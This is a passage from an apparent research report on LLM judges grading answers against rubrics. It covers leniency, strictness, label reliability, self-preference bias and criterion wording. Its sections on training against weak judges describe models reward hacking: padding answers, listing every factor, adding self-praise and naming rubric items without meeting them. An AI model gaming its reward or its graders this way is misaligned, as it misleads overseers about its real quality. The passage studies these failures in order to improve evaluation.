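The clearest evidence of strict judges comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans and asked 25 machine-learning experts to assess plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts marked each plan against its rubric. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the plans on the same criteria, and Goel and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of the expert majority.

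| Judge | Met criteria credited (trained model's plans) | Unmet criteria refused (trained model's plans) | Met criteria credited (untrained model's plans) | Unmet criteria refused (untrained model's plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 29.3% | 95.0% | 22.1% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 96.2% | 31.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 89.2% | 49.4% | 90.7% |

These judges gave very little false credit, but they denied credit for more than half of the criteria that the experts considered met. GPT-5-Thinking's $P_+$ on the trained model's plans is about 0.07, far below JudgeLM-7B's.

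But the experts and the judges probably applied different standards. Goel and colleagues say the experts were generally lenient, accepting a criterion if the plan addressed it, "even if imperfectly". The paper's grading scheme for models is much stricter, and counts a criterion as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general guidelines. These require, among other things, specific detail, a well-justified rationale and efficient use of money and effort. Under that scheme, the online shop's chatbot could state the refund rule perfectly and still fail the criterion for not explaining why the limit is 30 days.

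So the table measures how far a strict model's grading differs from generous human grading. Some of the model's refusals to give credit might be correct if the experts had marked strictly. Others would be wrong on any fair reading, because the model marked a plan down for something its rubric never mentioned. Goel and colleagues suggest that people and models interpret partial fulfilment differently, and a test of leniency needs a settled rule for how to treat it.

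The same researchers found the opposite problem during training. Models small enough to run on their own machines were often too lenient when grading rubrics directly, and the researchers made their grader list a plan's weaknesses before giving any verdicts.

RuVerBench provides evidence that a judge can be too strict under a single written standard. Peng and colleagues read the incorrect verdicts of three leading judges and found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records. It often treated optional conditions as compulsory or enforced conditions that the situation had not triggered. As an example of the second mistake, a shop's rubric might say, "If the customer asks about earphones, states that opened ones can't be returned," and a judge might fail a reply for omitting this when the customer had asked about a kettle. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive on coding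 and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

The judges partly switched roles on research reports. GPT-5.4 became permissive and often accepted partial reasoning or near matches, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting.

GPT-5.4's change may be partly due to the different mix of met and unmet criteria in the two domains. Research reports have 631 met and 984 unmet criteria, while coding records have 698 met and 145 unmet. A judge that got exactly 10% of each kind wrong in both domains would make about 63 false negatives and 98 false positives on research, but about 70 false negatives and 15 false positives on coding. Someone counting its mistakes would call it permissive on research and strict on coding, even though its error rates were the same in both. The mix can't explain the results for Claude Opus 4.7, which changed in the opposite direction,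 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was permissive in both domains. Some of the differences between judges are therefore real, and a team that picks a judge for its strictness in one kind of work shouldn't count on the same strictness in another.

### How firm are the reference labels?

All these rates treat the reference labels as correct. RuVerBench's two human groups agreed on 90.4% of items, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the items, and the kappa means that the groups achieved about 81% of the possible agreement beyond that. The labels for coding were less reliable than those for research. Measured against the final labels, the hired labellers had a balanced accuracy of 94.8% on coding, but the researchers' own group had only 86.2%, below GPT-5.4's score.

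The model-made labels in RUBRICEVAL are less certain. Two people checked a random sample of 160, and their agreed verdicts matched 85.0% of the labels (kappa 0.702). With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower.

Label errors can make a good judge look lenient or strict. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 criteria are truly met and 200 are truly unmet, and that 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 230 criteria will be labeled unmet, but 40 of those are really met. A perfect judge would credit these 40, so its apparent false positive rate would be 17%, while its apparent false negative rate would be only 1%. If 800 of the criteria were unmet instead, the two rates would swap, and the same judge would look strict.

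This matters for the estimates from Mahmoud and colleagues, where most criteria were probably unmet. Some of GPT-5's apparent false negatives could be criteria that the panel was too generous in marking as met. In a set where most criteria are met, such as RuVerBench's coding half, the same kind of error would make judges look more lenient than they are.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though most cases had only two verdicts. By comparison, the human markers in *Judging the Judges* matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time on trivia questions with short reference answers.

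The splits did not come from a few generous or severe physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose marking was unusual, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between individual physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from the particular case, and includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement about them.

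Physicians disagreed mainly about borderline answers and mostly agreed about those that were clearly good or clearly bad. This is partly arithmetic, because an answer that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for that, the pattern weakened but did not disappear.

The physicians could choose only "met" or "not met", so these data don't show how many of their disagreements were over partly met criteria. Some answers may have been borderline for other reasons. Under RuVerBench's guideline, an answer fails if it lacks any mandatory condition, which settles partly met cases in advance. This may be one reason its labellers agreed more often than the physicians did, although their task was also different.

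The odds that physicians would disagree also depended on the type of uncertainty in the medical question. They were about 2.5 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when there was no uncertainty, but no higher when the medicine itself was unsettled. Supplying the missing context might therefore make the labels more consistent, but probably not by much, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

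## What does false credit do to scores and to models trained on them?

False credit raises most scores, and it raises low ones more than high ones. Suppose an answer truly meets a share $s$ of its criteria. The judge credits those at its true positive rate (TPR) and the unmet ones at its false positive rate (FPR), so on average the measured share is

$$\text{measured share} = s \times \text{TPR} + (1-s) \times \text{FPR}$$

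Suppose a judge credits 95% of the criteria an answer meets and 30% of those it doesn't, and it marks two chatbots for the online shop. One chatbot meets 60% of its criteria and the other meets 40%. The judge gives them 69% and 56%, so both scores are too high, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13.

The gap is always multiplied by the same factor, TPR minus FPR, which is 0.65 here. The smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. Detecting the 13-point gap as reliably as the original 20-point gap would take a little over twice as many criteria.

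Even a lenient judge doesn't inflate every score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates true scores below a certain point and understates those above it. The point is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, the same quantity as $P_+$ in the leniency model. For this judge it is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. A chatbot that truly meets 95% of its criteria would score only about 92%, because it has few unmet criteria left to receive false credit. As chatbots improve, then, the same judge can go from flattering them to marking them down. (Anyone who knows both rates can solve the formula for $s$.)

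### When the ranking changes

If a judge credits met criteria at a higher rate than unmet ones, and both rates are the same for every system, the measured scores keep the systems in their true order, apart from chance variation. If the rates differ between systems, the scores can put them in the wrong order.

Suppose the better of two chatbots meets 60% of its criteria and leaves out anything it lacks information on, so the judge credits only 10% of its unmet criteria. The worse one meets 50% but writes something vague about every topic, and the judge credits 40% of its unmet criteria. If the judge credits 95% of the criteria that each chatbot does meet, the better one scores 61% and the worse one 67.5%.

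Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The judge was grading whole answers rather than individual rubric items. False credit also wasn't the only cause of the reversal, because the judge understated Gemma's accuracy and so must have rejected some correct answers.

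On rubric items, too, some judges give false credit to their own answers more often than to other models' answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges and divided each one's false positive rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 but 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which gave false credit to its own answers less often than to the others. On coding problems, where unit tests settled whether each item was met, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. The ratio was zero in the easiest of four difficulty bands but between 7 and 15 in the other three, which suggests that the bias wasn't only due to GPT-5's failures being harder to spot.

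Pombal and colleagues also measured how much judges change HealthBench scores by favoring their own answers, after subtracting each judge's general leniency or strictness. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points and marked GPT-5 down by 12.5. The exact sizes are uncertain because the reference was a majority vote of five models, not physicians. Judges favored their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about following instructions, so the mix of items in a rubric can also affect the ranking.

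Newer models still show self-preference. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than its marking of others would predict, about twice the gap between first and second place. These were overall scores, not verdicts on individual rubric items.

The effect of a false credit on the score also depends on the item's weight. With the weights from Gunjal and colleagues, one false credit on the essential criterion can lift an answer from 50% to 100%, while one on the optional criterion adds only 15 percentage points. A judge with a low false positive rate can therefore still distort scores badly if its few errors fall on the most heavily weighted criteria.

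### Training against a weak judge

A benchmark scores answers that already exist, but in reinforcement learning the judge's verdicts also change how the model answers later. The model can therefore learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly credits, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions in separate runs. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the judge marked each answer against the question's rubric. The reward for an answer was

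$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k z_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-z_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where the weights $w_k$ and verdicts $z_k$ are the same as in the basic score formula. An answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion that the judge credits and of every listed fault that it avoids. All the weights in these runs were positive, so the reward was just the weighted share of credited criteria.

The training method, GRPO, compares the 16 answers and makes the better ones more likely. If the judge credits a criterion in all 16, that criterion doesn't affect the comparison, so the model learns nothing from it. False credit does more harm when only some of the answers receive it. Suppose a judge rejects replies that never mention returns but credits "we'll sort it out" as a promise of a full refund. Training then pushes the shop's chatbot towards the vague phrase, but not towards stating the actual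 rule, because a reply that states it scores no higher.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other training settings the same. In science, the weak judge agreed with the majority of their three-model panel on 75.8% of verdicts, and the strong judge on 92.1%. The gap was smaller in medicine. Every 25 training steps, the panel also marked the model's answers to the test questions, but its verdicts played no part in training.

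Their main measure, the exploitation rate, looks only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the one before:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

| Field | Weak judge, first checkpoint | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
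|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the credit the model was newly earning. Rejection rates for larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. With the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend.

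The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge isn't making more mistakes. When genuine improvements run out, false credits make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria. And since the model writes fresh answers at each checkpoint, a criterion that loses credit counts as new each time it regains it.

Comparing the two rewards gives more direct evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the score from the panel's unanimous verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising until the end, or very nearly the end. So the model did improve at first, but the training reward couldn't be used to tell when to stop training. The answers also grew to about four times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the strong judge.

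Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrowed as the panel's score rose, and under the weak judge it stopped narrowing around when the panel's score peaked. The correlation between the two was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each run.

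### Checking the result from outside

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the models from the two medical runs on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which has different questions and rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The untrained model scored 21.4 out of 100. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report this loss as 25% of the gain, though the scores they list give about 19%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 at step 350 and ended at 31.6.

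The model trained under the weak judge still finished well above its starting point on HealthBench. However, false credit kept it from improving as much as it could have, and the later training made it worse.

The reference panel's verdicts are also uncertain. Its unanimous rejections and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, both scored a macro F1 of about 0.80 against the human experts' verdicts in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. These results support calling GPT-4o-mini the weaker judge, but they don't show that the panel is right when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been fair.

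Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a criterion counts only if all three panel members reject it. That holds only if the unanimous rejections are nearly always correct. The difference between the two judges is more reliable because the same panel marked all the runs, although each combination of judge and field had only one run.

### Which errors do the most damage?

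Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided uncertain references by choosing a task with an exact true score. A small model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action by naming the deciding factors, which a computer can work out exactly. After earlier training to imitate examples, the model had a true score of 0.731. The researchers then trained it against graders with known faults.

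| Grader used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant factors in the explanation | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Works from a rulebook with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of factors at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of factors at random | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of factors at random | 0.641 |

In two training runs against a grader that ignored irrelevant factors, the model learned to name nearly everything. One late explanation listed eight factors when only three mattered. The grader's own score at the end of the first run was 0.940. A model might exploit a lenient rubric judge in much the same way, by mentioning every topic in case one earns credit.

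The grader with the missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, but it did no measurable harm because it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Errors matter in this kind of training when they change the order of the answers. For the same amount of misordering, graders that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too low.

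I would be wrong to take that as a licence for strictness, though.

 

Heavy random error lowered scores on average and still left the model worse than it started. The padding grader again did harm in further runs with other software and another model, but the loss was much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a test on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives.

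In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric judge and deliberately distorted the reward by adding a fixed bonus whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

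The model exploited the planted fault in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. If the same holds for rubric items, a model should start exploiting false credit for half-met criteria quite early, because partial content is common in answers that are otherwise good.

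### Easy items that make up for a critical one

Quality still fell under an accurate judge when the rubric left some faults unpenalised. After Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run with the strong judge, models that marked without a rubric rated the trained model's overall quality at 3.9 out of 7, down from 4.9 before training.

Adding up separate criteria creates another weakness. Suppose the shop's rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and only one covers the refund rule. A reply that gets the rule wrong but mentions packaging, postage and everything else scores 90%. A short reply that gives the rule and three other useful facts scores 40%. Each criterion adds the same amount to the score however hard it is to meet, so a model in training will tend to meet the easy ones.

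*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medicine by training Qwen3-4B on rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 items, then scoring it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score used the detailed criteria for each conversation. The appropriateness score used separate criteria agreed on by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria.

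The incentive to name rubric items without discussing them existed before training began. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, adding such a mention raised the reward by an average of 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then tried requiring related criteria to hold together. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If $p_j$ is the chance that an answer meets criterion $j$, and these chances are independent, a small improvement on criterion $i$ is worth

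$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_g}{\sum_h W_h}\prod_{j \in g,\, j \ne i} p_j$$

where $W_g$ is the weight of the group $g$ that contains it. In a group of three, if the answer meets each of the other two criteria half the time, the improvement earns at a quarter of the group's full rate. Once the other two are almost certain, it earns at nearly the full rate. An isolated easy item is therefore worth little, while the last missing piece is worth a lot.

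| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, critical ones given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Separate criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that fail the whole group | 36.8 | 35.0 |
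| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while tripling the weight of critical items recovered none. But groups with partial credit and a single overall score did as well as strict groups, so the results are stronger evidence against rewarding each criterion separately than for all-or-nothing marking. None of these rewards brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's level. Answers could still gain by adding material, because the group scores were added together.

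The effect also depends on the subject. On a different set of appropriateness criteria, training on separate items lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them in creative and practical writing.

Lenient judging probably made the medical result worse. A judge from the same family as the training judge credited physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the study's main judge, rejected. This happened for 27.5% of the criteria on the untrained model's answers and 44–46% on the trained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is itself an imperfect reference. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a balanced F1 measure, just below the average of 0.65 among physicians.

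An error-prone judge denies earned credit more often when criteria are grouped. Suppose a program credits a group of three criteria only if the judge marks all three as met. Using the earlier rates, the judge marks a met criterion as met 95% of the time and an unmet one 30% of the time. If its errors are independent, an answer that meets all three gets the group's credit only 86% of the time, compared with 95% for each criterion marked separately. An answer that misses one wrongly gets the whole group's credit 27% of the time, and one that misses two gets it 9% of the time.

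## How does the wording of a criterion change what gets credited?

A loosely worded criterion lets incomplete answers get credit even when the judge applies it correctly, which anyone can check by reading the criterion against a few answers. Wording can also make the judge more or less likely to make mistakes. Testing this takes experiments, and most of them measure only how well judges agree with people, which can improve even if judges give false credit just as often.

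### Five versions of the refund criterion

The online shop could word its refund requirement in at least five ways:

- **Topic only:** "Mentions returns."
- **Vague:** "Explains the return policy."
- **Full sentence:** "States that unopened items can be returned within 30 days for a full refund."
- **Split:** "States that a returned item must be unopened"; "States that the customer has 30 days to return an item"; "States that the shop refunds the full price of a returned item."
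- **Near-miss:** the full sentence, followed by "Not met if the answer gives another time limit, offers only store credit, or omits the condition that the item is unopened."

The table shows the correct verdicts. The full sentence and the near-miss version share a column because their verdicts are the same.

| Answer | Topic only | Vague | Full sentence or near-miss | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
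| "We do have a return policy. You can read it on our website." | Met | Not met | Not met | 0 of 3 |
| "You can probably get all your money back on an unopened item, if you act within about a month." | Met | Unclear | Not met | 1 of 3 |
| "You have 30 days." | Met | Unclear | Not met | 1 of 3 |
| "You can return unopened items within 60 days for a full refund." | Met | Met | Not met | 2 of 3 |
| "Yes. If the box is still sealed, send it back within 30 days and we'll refund everything you paid." | Met | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |

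"Mentions returns" credits everything. A judge that passes the first answer is right to do so, because the criterion asks only for the topic.

The criterion "Explains the return policy" has two faults. It doesn't specify how much explanation is enough, so judges will differ over "You have 30 days." It also leaves out the policy itself, so a judge can't tell that an answer of 60 days is wrong. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as an example of the second fault and corrects it by adding that the capital is Ottawa. A good judge could probably grade that item without the addition, but it couldn't check a particular shop's time limit unless the criterion stated it. Human rubric writers for *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) were also told to include the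 correct fact in each criterion, because the judge must decide from the criterion and the answer alone.

The full sentence fixes both faults, so any remaining false credit is the judge's error. The near-miss version is meant to reduce those errors. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists several ways to make a vague term precise, including thresholds, decision rules, and examples of what does and doesn't qualify. It is probably most useful to name the near misses that judges are known to credit, such as an answer that leaves out a condition or gives a related idea like store credit.

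This is a reasonable guess based on the kinds of error judges make, but I know of no test that adds a near-miss clause and changes nothing else. The clause could also backfire if a judge treats its list of near misses as complete and credits an answer that promises a full refund "minus a restocking fee".

### Verbs, figures and lists

An answer can meet a "mentions" criterion by bringing up the topic, while "states" requires a claim. "Explains" usually requires a reason as well, but it's safer to name the reason in the criterion, as in "States that opened earphones can't be returned and gives hygiene as the reason." A missing reason or qualifier was a common source of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues collected.

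Wording can also settle in advance whether an implied claim counts. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, labels every criterion by whether the answer must state its content or may imply it. The shop might require an explicit promise of a refund but accept an implied apology. The Arabic benchmark's judge and experts disagreed systematically on implicit cultural criteria, so the label matters most where the rubric allows implication.

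Some wordings reward an answer for announcing something instead of doing it. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes rubrics automatically and then removes criteria that a weak, evasive answer could pass. One such criterion is "Provides explicit formulas or step-by-step procedures". An answer can print a formula and still get the calculation wrong, so they suggest naming the result that the answer must compute. They also object to criteria that reward hedging, and replace "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" with a requirement to state the value and use it consistently.

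Third, they warn against negative criteria. "Does not give a time limit other than 30 days" rules out the 60-day answer, but "We do have a return policy" passes it, as would a blank reply. Yet the same system's guide for writing criteria recommends "Does not..." items for mistakes that models are likely to make. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a negative item only supplements a positive one that requires the right fact.

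Removing weak criteria from Rubricon's rubrics raised the average rank correlation between their scores and expert rubrics' scores from 0.395 to 0.408, though on one of the four benchmarks the correlation fell from 0.376 to 0.354. The same step removed criteria that a weak model's answers passed more often than a strong model's, so the gain can't be attributed to wording alone. The correlation also doesn't measure false credit.

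A criterion that includes a figure should specify what the figure refers to. Tkachenko and colleagues criticise one that asks for a price-earnings ratio of 22.2 without naming the company or the year. A shop's criterion "Mentions 30 days" has the same problem, because "Delivery can take up to 30 days" meets it even if the criterion was meant to check a different period. If the shop would also accept "a month", the criterion should explicitly allow it.

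A list in a criterion can lead to incorrect grading when the writer and the judge interpret it differently. Under the judge's instructions in *RuACT* (2026), one example is enough to satisfy a list introduced by "such as" or "including". But someone who writes "Explains the return policy, including the time limit, the condition and the refund" probably wants all three, and under this rule the answer "You have 30 days" could pass. It is safer to write "States all of the following" or "States at least one of the following".

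A criterion that asks for a number of items should state whether that number is exact or a minimum. "Lists three ways to return an item" leaves it unclear whether a fourth is allowed. The judge prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) includes a warning that "exactly", "at least" and "every" are not interchangeable, but this only helps if the criterion contains one of those words. The criterion should also list the acceptable items. Otherwise, a judge could count "by post" and "by mail" as two of the three ways.

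### What splitting costs

Guides to writing rubrics often advise splitting any criterion that joins requirements with "and", because a narrow question should be easier to judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) observes that a judge asked a compound question often focuses on the most prominent part. For records of coding agents' work, it replaced the broad question of whether the work was correct with three narrower ones about the task's requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. This comparison shows a benefit from checking more things, but not that three narrow questions beat the original broad one.

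The drawback of splitting a criterion is that a wrong answer can earn partial credit. Suppose the refund requirement is worth three points. As a single criterion, it gives the 60-day answer no points. If it is split into three criteria worth one point each, the 60-day answer gets two points and "You have 30 days" gets one, even though the 60-day answer is the one most likely to cost a customer money.

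The next table adds an imperfect judge that credits 95% of met criteria and 30% of unmet ones.

| Elements the answer really contains | Correct credit, one criterion | Correct credit, split | Average credit from the imperfect judge, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 1 of 3 | 0% | 33% | 52% |
| 2 of 3 | 0% | 67% | 73% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

When a criterion that requires three elements is split into three equally weighted criteria, an answer with two of the elements gets 67% of the credit even from a perfect judge. Splitting therefore lowers the average credit for such answers only if the judge wrongly credited the single criterion more than two-thirds of the time, an error rate that would make the judge a poor choice anyway.

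*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) sets out a way to measure this on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. It replaces one criterion worth $P$ points with $N$ criteria worth $P/N$ each, then has the same grader mark the same answers again. Apart from the grader's own inconsistency, any change in the scores must then come from the structure of the rubric. The prediction is that splitting an "and" criterion raises scores and splitting an "or" criterion lowers them. Careless splitting can therefore make a rubric too lenient or too strict. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to offer returns "by post or in a shop", an answer that offers only the post deserves full credit, but it would get half after a split.

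Splitting a criterion also loses the connections between its elements. The reply "Unopened items get store credit, and faulty ones get a full refund within 30 days" contains the condition, the figure and the remedy, but attaches them to the wrong things. It would pass all three separate checks, such as "Mentions 30 days", even though it fails the full-sentence criterion.

Tkachenko and colleagues allow an exception to splitting when the elements are of little use on their own. They keep a place's latitude and longitude in one criterion but split the price-earnings ratios of two companies. By that test, the refund criterion should stay whole, because a customer who learns the time limit but not the condition may open the box and lose the refund.

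*From Structure to Validity* (2026) splits a compound criterion into parts that are each necessary to it, and can keep the original as their parent. As a compromise, a program can then give the criterion's credit only when every part is met. The judge gets narrow questions and the answer gets no partial credit, but some complete answers will lose credit because of the judge's errors.

Split criteria should also be independent of one another. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that one early mistake can otherwise make an agent fail several criteria. If the shop has separate criteria for the 30-day limit and the last date the customer can return the order, a reply with the wrong limit will probably fail both. The paper also marks some criteria as conditional and leaves them out of the score when their condition doesn't arise. It attributes about half of its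 judge's improvement in agreement with people to good rubric design, but calls that evidence anecdotal.

### Do judges react to the wording?

Better wording helps only if it affects the judge's verdicts. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. It did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8. This may only mean that some requirements are harder to meet than others, since a classifier could learn which ones answers usually miss.

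They then ran two more direct tests on HealthBench criteria. In the first, a model wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, a model reversed the meaning of the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of pairs for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

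These results look very poor, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, old model. Some of the reversed criteria may also not have been true opposites. If "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "recommends against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but they don't report how many of the unchanged verdicts were "met" both times, so it's unclear how much of the problem is leniency.

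Newer judges can still misjudge a negative criterion. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested their judges on a HealthBench criterion that passes an answer only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, passed a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku's explanation correctly said that the reply should fail, but its verdict was "met", apparently because it confused finding the fault with meeting the criterion. This was a single invented example, but it suggests phrasing criteria so that "met" always means the answer did what it should.

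### Tests that count false credit

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a better-written rubric can reduce leniency. The RubricCraft system writes a rubric for a task, grades a real attempt with it, and repairs criteria that overlook errors or penalise valid alternatives. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each produced a workbook for each of 259 spreadsheet tasks, and a judge graded each workbook from 0 to 4. For comparison, the model that wrote RubricCraft's rubric also wrote one from only the task and the original workbook, and the same judge used both.

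Of the 777 workbooks, 312 were wrong, meaning that fewer than 80% of the cells that mattered matched the benchmark's correct version. The judge passed 29.5% of the wrong workbooks with RubricCraft's rubrics and 42.6% with the comparison rubrics. With RubricCraft's rubrics, the judge also failed none of the 190 workbooks that the benchmark's own checker accepted, compared with 2.6% under the comparison rubrics, so it wasn't just being stricter.

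These are passes for whole workbooks, so they don't give a false positive rate for single criteria. RubricCraft also had a large advantage because its rubric generator was given the difference between the original workbook and the correct one, while the writer of the comparison rubric was not.

The gain came from the first draft of the rubrics, not the later repairs. In three rounds of grading, the judge passed 29.5% to 35.2% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong workbooks with the finished rubrics, and 32.7% with the rubrics as first written. The writer of the first draft had seen the answer and followed detailed instructions. The result fits the advice to put the required fact in the criterion, although the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the answer from that of the instructions. Greater length doesn't explain the gain, since the comparison rubrics were 4.9 times as long.

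Repairing criteria against real attempts can also make them more lenient. Hasanbeig and colleagues also repaired criteria using attempts from all three models. On the tasks where only this method changed the rubric, the judge passed 61% of the GPT-6 Astra workbooks that the benchmark counted as wrong, up from 11%. Some of the repaired criteria allowed a mistake that all three models had made. Others correctly departed from the benchmark. Models that reviewed 19 cases found that the benchmark's supposedly correct workbook was wrong in 11 of them. Some of the "false" passes in the main comparison may therefore have been fair.

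The information available to the judge mattered about as much as the rubric. When the workbooks lacked calculated values, the judge passed 43% to 52% of the incorrect workbooks, even with RubricCraft's own rubrics.

A second study measures false alarms instead of false credit. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to flag faults such as excessive praise or shallow reasoning. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) reworded many of MagicSchool's rubrics so that a judge would flag only clear failures, or only those that dominated a response. They also merged some checklists so that a single item could no longer trigger a flag. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 48.9% (43 of 88).

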